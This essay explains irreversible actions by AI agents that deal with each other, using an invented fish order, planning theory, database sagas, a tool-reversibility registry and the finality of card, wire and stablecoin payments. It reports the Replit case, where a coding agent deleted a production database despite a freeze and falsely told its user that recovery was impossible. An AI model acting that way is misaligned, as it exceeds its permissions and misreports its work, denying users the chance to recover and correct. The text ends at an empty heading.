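# Irreversible Actions Between AI Agents

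## How mistakes between AI agents are normally corrected

An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions and carries them out for someone with little step-by-step direction. Businesses already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, book freight and answer customers, and consumers have begun to use their own agents to deal with those businesses. Agents from different developers can misunderstand each other. Usually someone notices the mistake, the money is returned, and a programmer changes the software. But some actions cannot be reversed, so an ordinary misunderstanding can cause a permanent loss.

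In an invented example, a restaurant's AI agent does its buying. The kitchen needs 40 kilograms of fish, and the agent sends the supplier an order for "40". The supplier packs its fish in 10-kilogram crates at $90 each, so the restaurant expects four crates and a bill of $360. But the supplier's AI agent, which comes from another developer, counts in crates and reads the order as 40 crates, or 400 kilograms. The restaurant has authorized the supplier to collect payment for each order without asking again, so the supplier's agent collects $3,600, which is $3,240 too much.

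Suppose the restaurant's manager sees the charge an hour later and phones the supplier. The supplier still has the fish whole in its cold store, so it sends four crates and refunds $3,240. The next day the restaurant's developer changes its agent to write "kg" after every quantity, and the supplier's developer changes its agent to reject any order without a unit. The restaurant's next order goes through correctly.

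Now suppose the manager phones just as quickly, but the supplier's staff have already cut all 400 kilograms into portions, and the payment system does not let anyone cancel a completed transfer. The supplier answers that it filled the order it received and will not give a refund. Both developers make the same changes as before, and these work equally well, but the restaurant has still paid $3,240 for 360 kilograms of fish that it never wanted and cannot serve before it spoils.

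Much of the software in this story exists. On 10 November 2026 GrubMarket, which sells software to food distributors, introduced an AI agent that reads vendors' invoices and receipts, extracts the products, quantities, units and costs, and drafts a purchase order. According to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026), staff can review each draft before they create the order, so they could catch a stray 40. GrubMarket's announcement included no accuracy results.

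Deals with an agent on each side are rarer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. The closest thing to a trial with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which the company's agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Every agent was one of Anthropic's Claude models, so the trial cannot show how agents from different developers would interact.

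### Why two working agents can disagree about an order

Most new AI agents run on a large language model, which is trained on text and takes instructions in ordinary language. Reid and colleagues describe how such an agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it with whatever tools it has, observing the outcome, and repeating. The loop lets an agent recover from many errors without help. If a website rejects a form, the agent sees the rejection and tries something else. In the fish order, neither agent has anything to react to, because the supplier's agent collected the $3,600 it meant to collect and the restaurant's agent got a confirmation for the 40 it meant to order. Reid and colleagues describe this sort of miscommunication between organisations as a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation and, by that interpretation, nothing has gone wrong.

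The general name for this problem is miscoordination, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as agents with a mutual and clear objective failing to align their behaviour to achieve it. The term can also cover agents whose interests only partly coincide, such as the restaurant and the supplier. They may haggle over price, but when the order goes out both want the right amount of fish to arrive. After the mistake their interests conflict, because a supplier that holds $3,600 and a room full of cut fish has a reason to insist that 40 meant crates.

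Agents developed independently are more likely to miscoordinate, because nobody has trained or tested them together. Each may follow a convention that works well among similar agents but conflicts with the other's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* tested such a conflict with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. One copy was trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Because the experiment was designed to create a conflict and had few runs, it doesn't estimate how often agents clash in practice, but it does show that training each agent well on its own local rule can make the pair worse at coordinating.

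Agents can clash without misunderstanding each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. They will never reach a deal, even one that would suit both. In the fish order, the mismatch instead leads to a sale, and money changes hands because of it.

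A stricter message format helps with part of this. Reid and colleagues invent a travel-booking case in which a chatbot passes along a contractor's request in plain prose, leaving out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would have found two fields empty and asked. But a form would not have prevented the mistake in the fish order if its quantity field had no agreed unit, because an entry of 40 would have passed every check for completeness. Reid and colleagues note that the two sides can also interpret fields such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently in practice. They recommend that the organisations also agree in advance on what the key terms mean.

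### Correction through use

Developers do not expect to foresee every such gap. They correct agents through use, by releasing them, watching for failures, changing them and releasing them again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical round. For each failure, the developer logs what the agent received, the steps it took and the error that followed, then sorts the failures by type to find the ones that recur. The easiest fix is to rewrite the agent's instructions. Before releasing the rewrite, the developer runs it against a regression suite, a set of tests that check whether a change has broken something that used to work. If rewriting isn't enough, the developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples. Finally, the developer compares the new version with the old one on live traffic.

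The fish order is quick to correct. The log contains the number 40 with no unit, and one more line of instructions fixes this type of error. Developers can then add the case to the regression suite so that a later change does not bring the error back.

Finding the cause of a mistake is harder when two companies' agents are involved. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation's logs and monitoring stay separate unless someone has arranged to join them. The restaurant's developer sees an order for 40 and a charge of $3,600, while the supplier's developer sees an order for 40 and a correct calculation, so someone has to compare the two records. It also helps to log what each agent inferred as well as what it received, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

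Without such a record, the search can stop early. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose grocery agent had 72 eggs delivered to him in four cartons of 18. When Smith asked why, the agent found no note explaining the quantity, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his list, but his list did not include eggs. The story rests on screenshots that Smith posted, and the eggs did little harm, but a developer has very little to correct when an agent cannot explain its order.

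One round of correction is seldom enough. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) follows an automatic braking system through three versions. The first braked unnecessarily and missed some child pedestrians. After its developers worked on those faults, the remaining failures involved certain clothing and bad weather. The example also shows that a system can fail because its requirements are incomplete, even when the program has no fault. Engineers and the people who depend on the system then have to decide what it should do. In the fish order, both agents did what their developers had specified, but no one had specified the unit. Researchers do not yet know whether, or under what conditions, repeated rounds eventually produce a system that meets its requirements.

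### Correcting the rule and repairing the loss

Correction through use improves the agent, but it does not give the restaurant its money back. When a mistake is handled well, the developer corrects the rule so that the agent does not repeat the mistake, and somebody separately repairs the loss it has already caused. People tend to treat these as one step because in everyday software they happen together.

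In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database without permission while Jason Lemkin, the founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's checkpoints, which are saved copies of an earlier state, restored the database. The agent had also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, and Replit changed it to search the company's documentation before answering. This corrected a rule about how the agent answers questions, but not the rule that would have prevented the deletion.

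Replit could repair the loss because it controlled both the agent and the copies. Money and goods that have gone to another company are harder to retrieve. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a developer can always roll back an agent's own context and beliefs by deleting the recent part, but can only sometimes roll back its changes to the outside world. The supplier's developer could delete the mistaken order from its agent's memory, but the $3,600 would stay in the supplier's account. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, treats rollback of any sort as the rarest capability in the field, and undoing a committed payment or deletion as rarer still.

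Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which limit its consequences once it is under way. Agreeing on a unit is a prevention control for the next order, but the restaurant still needs to recover from this one, and it cannot undo its agent's commitment to another organisation alone. It has to rely on the supplier's cooperation, a dispute clause in a contract, or a court, all of which work at human speed. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* likewise warns that a manufacturer may face a dispute over cancellation if its agent misreads demand data and orders too much stock. A buyer also cannot count on the company that sold it the agent to cover the loss, since standard contracts typically cap that company's liability at the fees the customer has paid.

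Even a supplier that agrees to a refund may not be able to undo every effect of the mistake. A refund is a new payment that makes up for the old one, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026) caution in *Can You Undo It?* that a refund alone does not show that all the consequences are under control. If the $3,240 was meant for wages due that afternoon, a refund a week later comes too late to pay them on time.

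When the supplier keeps the money, the restaurant bears the loss even though the rule is correct from the next morning. Correction through use still protects later orders, but it begins only after the restaurant has been harmed. Roughly, an act is irreversible when the parties can neither undo it nor adequately make up for it, though an exact definition takes some care.

Four kinds of action between agents can cause a loss like this. An agent can make a payment that can't be cancelled after a certain point. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements among its standard examples of irreversible actions. An agent can also trigger a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) that moves assets automatically once its conditions are met, even if the two sides understood those conditions differently. It can move something physical,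 such as a vehicle, a robot arm or the blade that cuts the fish. And it can disclose information to a counterparty (the agent, person or firm on the other side), who will still know it after the message is deleted.

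## What makes an action irreversible

People can undo a mistake by restoring everything the action changed to its earlier state, or by compensating for it with a further action, such as a refund, that leaves some difference behind. An action is irreversible when the parties can neither restore what it changed nor adequately compensate for it with the means and authority they have.

The fish order can end in any of these ways. If the manager notices the mistake before the supplier's agent collects any money or anyone packs a crate, the two companies can delete the order and everything is as it was. A refund while the fish is still whole compensates the restaurant, which has only gone without $3,240 for an hour. Once the staff have cut all 400 kilograms, a refund only moves the loss to the supplier, which is left with 360 kilograms of portions that will soon spoil.

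The word "adequately" calls for a judgement, since a refund that repays every dollar can still come too late.

### Reversible actions in planning theory

Automated planning is the part of computer science that works out which actions lead from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers in the field have studied how actions can be undone since at least 2008. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as the set of facts that are true at a given time, and an action as adding some facts and deleting others. They call an action reversible if a sequence of further actions, called a reverse plan, can restore exactly the original state. A planner needs to know whether a reverse plan exists, because an action without one can lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

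Whether an action can be reversed depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Faber and colleagues illustrate their notation with a world that has one fact and two actions, one that adds the fact and one that deletes it. Suppose the fact is "this customer may buy on credit". If the customer had no credit, an agent that adds the fact can undo this by deleting it. But if the customer already had credit, adding the fact changed nothing, and deleting it would take away credit the customer had before. The state afterwards is the same in both cases, so no single reverse plan works for both, and the agent has to know what was true before it acted.

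An action can also have a reverse plan that costs too much. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ask whether an agent can reverse an action within a given budget. Their example is a shopping agent for which most steps, such as searching or cancelling, cost one unit, while returning a shipped item costs ten. Suppose the agent places an order and then wants to go back to having the item in its cart. Before the item ships, the agent can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. After the item ships, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. With a budget of 5, the agent can reverse the order only before the item ships. When it places the order, the agent can't be sure which case it will face, so Canonaco and colleagues count the order as reversible only for a budget of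 at least 12.

The cost of 12 assumes that nothing goes wrong. If the item becomes unavailable just as the agent tries to put it back in the cart, the agent has to search and try again. The model assumes that an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, but it sets no limit on the number of attempts, so the cost has no upper limit either. That assumption fails if the shop has permanently sold out. The model also assumes that the shop never refuses a cancellation or a return, though real counterparties sometimes do.

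### Compensation in databases

A single database can routinely restore its earlier state. If a transaction fails halfway, the database puts the old values back, so either every change takes effect or none does. To do this, it keeps other users away from the affected data until the transaction ends. That is fine for a transfer that takes milliseconds but impractical for work that takes hours.

In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into short ones and pairing each with another transaction that compensates for it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps it has already completed, starting with the most recent. *Revisable by Design* and *Task-State Governance* both name *Sagas* as a forerunner of their own schemes for AI agents.

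Suppose a booking program reserves a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller can start again, but the airline may keep a cancellation fee, and another customer may have chosen a worse flight because the seat looked taken. Sagas allow effects like these to remain. They also require someone to design a compensating step for every step in advance.

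*Revisable by Design* sorts an AI agent's actions along the same lines. Creating a file is reversible, because the agent can delete it. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the agent can cancel it for a fee. Irreversible actions include settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data, and anything else that would be prohibitively expensive to compensate for. The paper argues that when users change their minds after the agent has acted, a more capable agent cannot avoid the fees or other losses involved in undoing the action. For example, a better model still can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines its classes, but it means that developers who want mistakes to be easier or less expensive to undo have to change the agent's tools, for instance by adding a cancel function, or postpone the steps that it cannot undo.

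### Three conditions for exact restoration

Planning theory usually assumes that the agent is allowed to carry out every step of a reverse plan. In a November 2026 preprint, Waghmare and Sufi give conditions for reversing an action that someone could check for a real tool. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full earlier state. The person or agent undoing the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

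The restaurant fails two of these tests in the fish order. It knows from its bank statement how much money it had before, but it has no authority to take money out of the supplier's account. The supplier, who counts as an outsider here, has also acted on the order by cutting the fish. A detailed log of the agent's actions would not solve either problem, since it only records what happened.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on who tries to undo it and when. Suppose an agent deletes a paragraph from a contract in a shared folder. The folder keeps old versions, but only the contract's owner has permission to restore them, so the agent cannot undo its own mistake. Five minutes later, a client reads the contract without the paragraph and signs it. The owner can still restore the old text, but that doesn't undo the signature. The price of a repair also matters, because few people will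 pay a lawyer $5,000 to fix a $300 mistake.

### A deleted message, a backup and the Replit database

If an agent posts the restaurant's supplier prices on a public page and deletes the post a minute later, the page returns to its earlier state, but anyone who read the prices still knows them. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Which view is right depends on the email. A correction is enough for a wrong opening time if it arrives before anyone sets out, but a competitor who has read a price will still know it after a correction.

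A backup can bring back the earlier state and still do harm. Suppose an agent edits a report, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and someone restores the copy from before the agent's edit. The file is now exactly as it was before the agent touched it, and the colleague's paragraph is gone. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four small text files:

- Restoring the whole saved copy always brought back the original text, and it always erased later work when there was any.
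- Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file since protected the later work, but left the agent's mistake in place.
- Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the program left the file alone for a person to sort out.

The researchers ran similar tests on Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and on SQLite, a small database program. In one test, an agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but also deleted the row. In another, Git's documented command for undoing a saved version worked in ordinary use, but when Git was halfway through combining two people's work, the command lost the record that this was under way. A third test used a tool that makes each database change permanent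 before it reports back, so the database's undo command had nothing to undo. The researchers could restore the old values only because they had saved them beforehand.

These tests show that an undo command can fail to restore everything or can destroy someone else's work. They don't measure how often recovery fails in practice, because they used made-up data on local computers, with two versions of each Git and database scenario and only one person writing at a time.

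In the Replit case, the agent made the opposite error and described a recoverable mistake as permanent. According to Fortune (2025), it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that barred it from changing anything. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Jason Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The deletion appears to have met all three conditions for exact restoration, because Replit had saved copies, Lemkin was able to use them, and neither report mentions an outsider acting on the missing data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future.

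If Lemkin had accepted the claim and kept working for a month, he would have had to give up that month's work to get the records back. The technology news site The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Replit also began to separate the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones, a change Fortune lists among the company's new safeguards. The separation is meant to prevent such a deletion, which correcting the agent's answers could not do.

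Rebuilding a system may not undo all the harm from deleting it. Later in 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and recreated a live environment, and a cost-tracking service in China was down for 13 hours, according to The Stack. Amazon blamed user error and an engineer who had given the agent overly broad permissions. Recreating the environment restored the service, but it could not undo the 13 hours customers had spent without access.

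### How common irreversible actions are

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to classify tools before an agent uses them. Their registry groups 536 tools into five classes. The tools come from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The examples in the table come from their Git and SQLite tests.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Share of the 536 tools |
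|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | Reading from a database | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen the change | Saving a version in Git | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Creating a database table | 3.4% |
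| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes that Git was about to save | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is sufficient | Writing to a database | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4. The number is high partly because Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its broadest effect, although their rules can put a narrower use of the same tool in a lower class. For example, a tool that can write anything to a database is in R4, even though its changes were recovered in tests when someone had saved the old values. R3 includes actions that people can reverse with some help. If that help never arrives, an R3 action is as permanent as an R4 action for the person affected.

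The registry is a draft that its developers wrote and checked with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75, were more severe for 67 and less severe for 6. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. He agreed with 30 of the 34 irreversible ratings in his sample, but moved 30 of the 31 restorable ratings to a worse class. His sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate of about half does not apply to the registry as a whole.

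The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. But his disagreements with the registry do show how much a rating depends on assumptions, such as whether outsiders might see a change or who would carry out the recovery. An action's name is also not enough to tell whether it can be undone. In the browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

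The paper comes from Two Much Labs, a small Singapore company, and none of its recovery tests involved a payment or a second company. It is therefore better evidence for the three conditions than for any particular percentage.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with 0.8% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) appearing to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic had its Claude model judge each call in a random sample of 998,481 that customers' software had made through its public programming interface.

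The two figures measure different things. The registry counts each tool once, however often agents call it, while Anthropic counted each call. Suppose an agent has five tools and one makes irreversible payments. If it calls its tools 500 times and makes four payments, 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its actions are. Long coding tasks also lower Anthropic's figure, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and an agent may edit the same file many times. The registry rates the worst a tool could do, whereas Claude judged what a particular call seemed to do.

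Neither figure is an error rate or accounts for the amount at stake. Anthropic also could not tell whether a call was real or part of a test. A payment agent deals with other companies all day, so its share of irreversible actions could easily be much higher than the average coding agent's.

### What a counterparty adds

When an agent changes its own company's files, the company can decide on its own to undo the change. Once an action reaches a counterparty, undoing it usually requires the counterparty's consent too. The data-security company Rubrik sells a tool that rolls back what agents do to files and databases. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

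In the shopping model, the agent can cancel on its own, but in the fish order the restaurant has to ask the supplier, and it cannot know when it orders whether the supplier would agree. The supplier may have a decent reason to refuse once its staff have cut the fish.

Reliance can also make an action irreversible. Reliance is further action that others take because they treat an earlier action as settled. Suppose the restaurant wants four crates but its order is for 40. The supplier's agent sees that 40 crates have left the cold store and orders 40 more from a wholesaler. The wholesaler's agent books a refrigerated truck, and the haulier's agent hires a driver through an employment agency, whose agent takes the driver off another job. Each of these agents acts sensibly, and none of them knows that the order was wrong.

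Even after the supplier agrees to cancel, the wholesaler's, haulier's and agency's agents must each agree too in order to undo the whole order. If each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 0.8³, or about 51%. With ten such agents, it falls to about 11%.

The chance that all three agree depends on whether their answers are independent. If they follow the same cancellation policy, they might always give the same answer, and the chance is then 80%. If no two of them ever refuse on the same occasion, it is 40%. The chance also depends on when they are asked, because an agent that would readily cancel a truck the evening before may refuse once the driver has set out.

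A mistake can sometimes be fixed without undoing every step that followed it. The supplier can refund the restaurant, keep the new crates and sell them to someone else, so that the wholesaler, the haulier and the agency never hear about the mistake. This works because someone else can use the fish. If the goods had been made to order, the supplier would have to absorb the cost or persuade the others to share it. Being able to rely on an action is also useful. Payment systems, for example, set a point of finality, after which nobody may cancel a transfer, partly so that people can safely act on the money they receive.

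### Why restarting an agent does not undo its actions

Developers often deal with a malfunctioning agent by restarting it from a checkpoint. This worked at Replit because a rollback returned the database and the agent's conversation to the same moment, so the agent's memory still matched the data. But if an agent has paid another company, a restart rolls back its memory without reversing the payment.

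Suppose the restaurant's manager tries to undo the fish order by restoring the agent to that morning's checkpoint. The agent no longer has a record of the order, and the kitchen's list still shows 40 kilograms, so the agent sends the order for "40" again. The supplier's agent has no reason to think this is the same order, so it collects another $3,600. The restaurant has now paid $7,200 for 800 kilograms of fish. Even without the manager's mistake, the agent can pay twice if its computer fails after it makes a payment but before it records it. After the restart, the agent finds a bill it has no record of paying and pays it again.

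*Task-State Governance* sums up the problem as "a checkpoint is not time travel". TaskVM, the paper's prototype, operates other companies' applications through their ordinary screens and cannot roll them back. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it would restore and flags any effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

Some actions are harmless to repeat. An agent that sets the delivery date to Friday twice still gets one delivery on Friday, but an agent that pays twice has paid double. A standard way to make payments safe to repeat is for the buyer's software to give each order a unique number and for the seller's software to ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

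For this to work after a restart, the number must be stored where the restart does not roll it back, and the agent must use the same one. An AI agent may not reuse the number by itself, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, as IT Brew points out. A restarted agent might invent a new number, and the supplier's agent would treat the request as a new order. It is safer to have an ordinary program issue the numbers. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC similarly recommended to IT Brew leaving critical tasks to fixed scripts that can log each change and save what is needed to reverse it.

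Waghmare and Sufi mention a related system, ACRFence, which records an agent's irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what the agent may retry after someone restores a checkpoint. In the fish order, a record like this could stop the agent from paying the second $3,600, but recovering the first payment would still depend on the supplier.

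## Settled payments

In the version of the fish order that ended badly, the payment system did not let anyone cancel a completed transfer. A restaurant that pays by card can often dispute a charge months later, but one that pays by bank wire can cancel only on a few narrow grounds, and one that pays in digital tokens usually can't cancel at all. An agent's choice of payment method therefore determines how long its mistakes can be corrected, even if nobody told it to consider that.

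### Paying for the fish by card, wire and stablecoin

Most payments go through three steps. The payer or its bank authorizes the amount. The banks on each side then clear the payment, which means exchanging its details and working out who owes what. Finally they settle it by moving the money.

Suppose the supplier's agent charges $3,600 to the card the restaurant keeps on file. The bank that issued the card authorizes the charge and holds the money, so the restaurant cannot spend it but the supplier does not have it yet. Until the supplier submits the charge for clearing, often at the end of the day, it can cancel the charge and the hold lapses. The banks usually settle within a few days.

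Even then the restaurant can ask its bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the supplier through the card network. A Mondaq article on payments by AI agents explains that Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit cards, lets customers dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They have 60 days from the statement that first shows the charge. Regulation Z's dispute rules don't protect businesses, so the restaurant would depend on Visa's or Mastercard's own dispute procedures, which have time limits that commonly run to 120 days. It might still lose, because the supplier can produce an order for 40 crates and proof that it delivered them.

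A supplier cannot collect money by wire, so the restaurant's agent would have to send it. This gives the agent one more chance to notice that the invoice is for $3,600 when it expected $360. If it pays anyway, the restaurant's bank sends the payment through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. Fedwire handles each payment individually as it arrives, and the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Funds Service* describes settlement as "immediate, final and irrevocable". Under the federal regulation published in eCFR, the Federal Reserve has paid the supplier's bank once it credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first.

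The restaurant can cancel a wire on its own only if its bank receives the cancellation in time to act before accepting the payment instruction. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs later cancellations. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), requires the bank's agreement unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without it. Each bank further along the chain must also cancel the order it sent. Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, cancellation works only if the payment was unauthorized or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid more than the recipient was due.

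The restaurant would say that it paid too much, but the two companies disagree about whether the supplier was entitled to $360 or $3,600. The law also requires the mistake to be in the transfer, and the supplier could reply that only the order was mistaken. If the restaurant's bank agrees to try to recover the money, the restaurant normally owes it any resulting loss and expenses, including lawyers' fees, even if the attempt fails. The supplier's bank can then recover the money from the supplier only as far as the general law on mistaken payments allows.

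A stablecoin is a blockchain token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. To pay with it, the restaurant's agent signs the transfer with a secret key that controls the restaurant's tokens. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and add the transfer to the ledger, so clearing and settlement happen together. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, notes that the network can delay or reorder transfers and that confirmation is probabilistic. A transfer becomes harder to remove from the ledger as more entries follow it, and recipients treat it as final after seconds or minutes, depending on the blockchain. After that, the restaurant gets its money back only if the supplier returns it or the issuer or a court intervenes.

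| | Card | Fedwire | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the supplier has the money | Usually within a few days | Usually the same day | Within seconds or minutes |
| How to stop the payment before then | The supplier cancels the charge | The restaurant tells its bank before the bank accepts the order | Rarely possible |
| Who can take the money back afterwards | The restaurant's bank, through a chargeback | The banks, if they agree and one of the legal grounds applies | Nobody, unless the issuer or a court intervenes |
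| Time limit for doing so | Commonly up to 120 days | None in the cancellation rule, but delay makes recovery harder | No general right to a reversal |

### Why payment systems make transfers final

In June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. The banking day was over in Germany but had only begun in New York, where its American bank stopped paying out dollars from Herstatt's account. The banks that had paid marks could not get them back, and they had claims against a failed bank instead of dollars.

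Finality did not protect those banks, because their own payments became final before the payments they were owed did. Regulators concluded that banks need to know exactly when each payment becomes final and that the two halves of an exchange should become final together. The Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, which central banks and securities regulators issued in 2012, require clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day a payment is due, and preferably sooner. The Principles also require systems that settle two linked payments to make each conditional on the other. CLS, a specialist bank, has settled currency trades this way since 2002.

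Without finality, a bank's failure could cancel payments that the recipients had already spent. Suppose the supplier uses the restaurant's $3,600 to pay a wholesaler, which uses it to pay its staff. If the liquidator of the restaurant's bank could take back the first payment, the supplier might not be able to pay its next bill, and the loss could spread to companies that had never dealt with the failed bank.

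Finality also protects sellers from customers who take the goods and then reverse the payment. Suppose the supplier makes a 5% profit, so a correct $360 order of fish costs it $342 and earns it $18. If one customer eats the fish and gets the money back, the supplier needs the profit from 19 honest orders to make up the loss. Mondaq warns that agents may make such disputes more common, because a customer who simply dislikes what the agent bought has a reason to claim that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Sellers with too many chargebacks face penalties and can lose their payment processor. Large sellers can pass some of the risk to the company that runs the agent, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

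The case for finality may be even stronger for agents than for people. An agent can buy from a seller it has never used before and may never use again, so neither side has a reputation to protect. Many things agents buy, such as a single search or a few lines of data, cost so little that investigating one dispute would cost more than thousands of sales bring in. If the seller knows that nobody can take the payment back, it can serve a stranger immediately without checking their identity.

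The supplier can still refund a payment after it becomes final, but finality determines who holds the money during a dispute. If the restaurant paid by card, its bank can take the money back without the supplier's consent, but after a wire or stablecoin transfer, the restaurant has to either persuade the supplier to return it or sue the supplier.

### How agents pay each other over the web

One of the main ways for agents to pay on the web is a standard called x402. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", a reply that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s for future use and that websites rarely sent. Suppose the supplier sells a live list of fish prices for two cents a copy:

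1. The restaurant's agent asks the supplier's server for the list.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the token it accepts, the amount and the address to pay.
3. The agent checks the terms against its spending limits, signs a payment of two cents and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server, or a company called a facilitator that acts for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The facilitator may also pay the network's fee and recover it later.
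5. When the blockchain has recorded the transfer, the server sends the list.

The agent does not need an account with the supplier, and the supplier does not need to send an invoice. Zhang and colleagues consider card networks a poor fit for this kind of purchase, because every small payment needs its own authorization. Stripe, a payments company, has a similar system called the Machine Payments Protocol.

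*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, reports that adoption of these systems is at an early stage, that most current products help people find and compare goods, and that people usually approve the purchase. The main risk it identifies is letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. In its proposed design, a language model works out what the user wants, and fixed rules handle authorization and settlement. A rule such as "ask a person before paying more than $500" would have stopped the fish payment, but a rule that only checks whether the restaurant's agent has permission to pay this supplier would have allowed it.

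### When the payment is final but the delivery has failed

In the price-list example, the server could fail between recording the payment and sending the list, or it could send last week's prices. Either way, the blockchain would still contain a valid two-cent payment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that x402 confirms the transfer but cannot show whether the seller delivered the right thing. The seller records delivery separately, if at all, and anyone investigating a complaint has to match the two records. The missing proof of delivery hardly matters for a two-cent purchase, but it would matter a great deal if the restaurant bought its fish the same way.

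The two sides can also disagree about when a payment became final. To save time and fees, some systems let agents exchange signed promises to pay during the day and settle the total on the blockchain later. Suppose the supplier's agent accepts such a promise as payment at 9 a.m. and has the fish cut, while the restaurant's agent treats the payment as pending until the blockchain records it that evening. If the restaurant cancels at noon, each agent has followed its own rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that these arrangements make it hard to establish a single point at which a payment becomes final, and that a delayed or inconsistent signal may lead an agent to retry a payment.

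Two agents could avoid this disagreement by agreeing in advance which event counts as payment. Making payment depend on delivery is harder. One design in the survey, A402, lets the seller collect its payment only by releasing a secret that depends on having done the work. This could work for a calculation or a data file, but software cannot use a secret to check whether a crate contains fish. A402 also would not have prevented the original mistake, since the supplier did deliver the 40 crates its agent thought the restaurant had ordered.

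The survey compares designs rather than counting failures, so it shows where such payments can go wrong but not how often. It also describes a proposal to store proof on the blockchain of what the user authorized, so that others could check a payment against it. Mainstream systems have not adopted this.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

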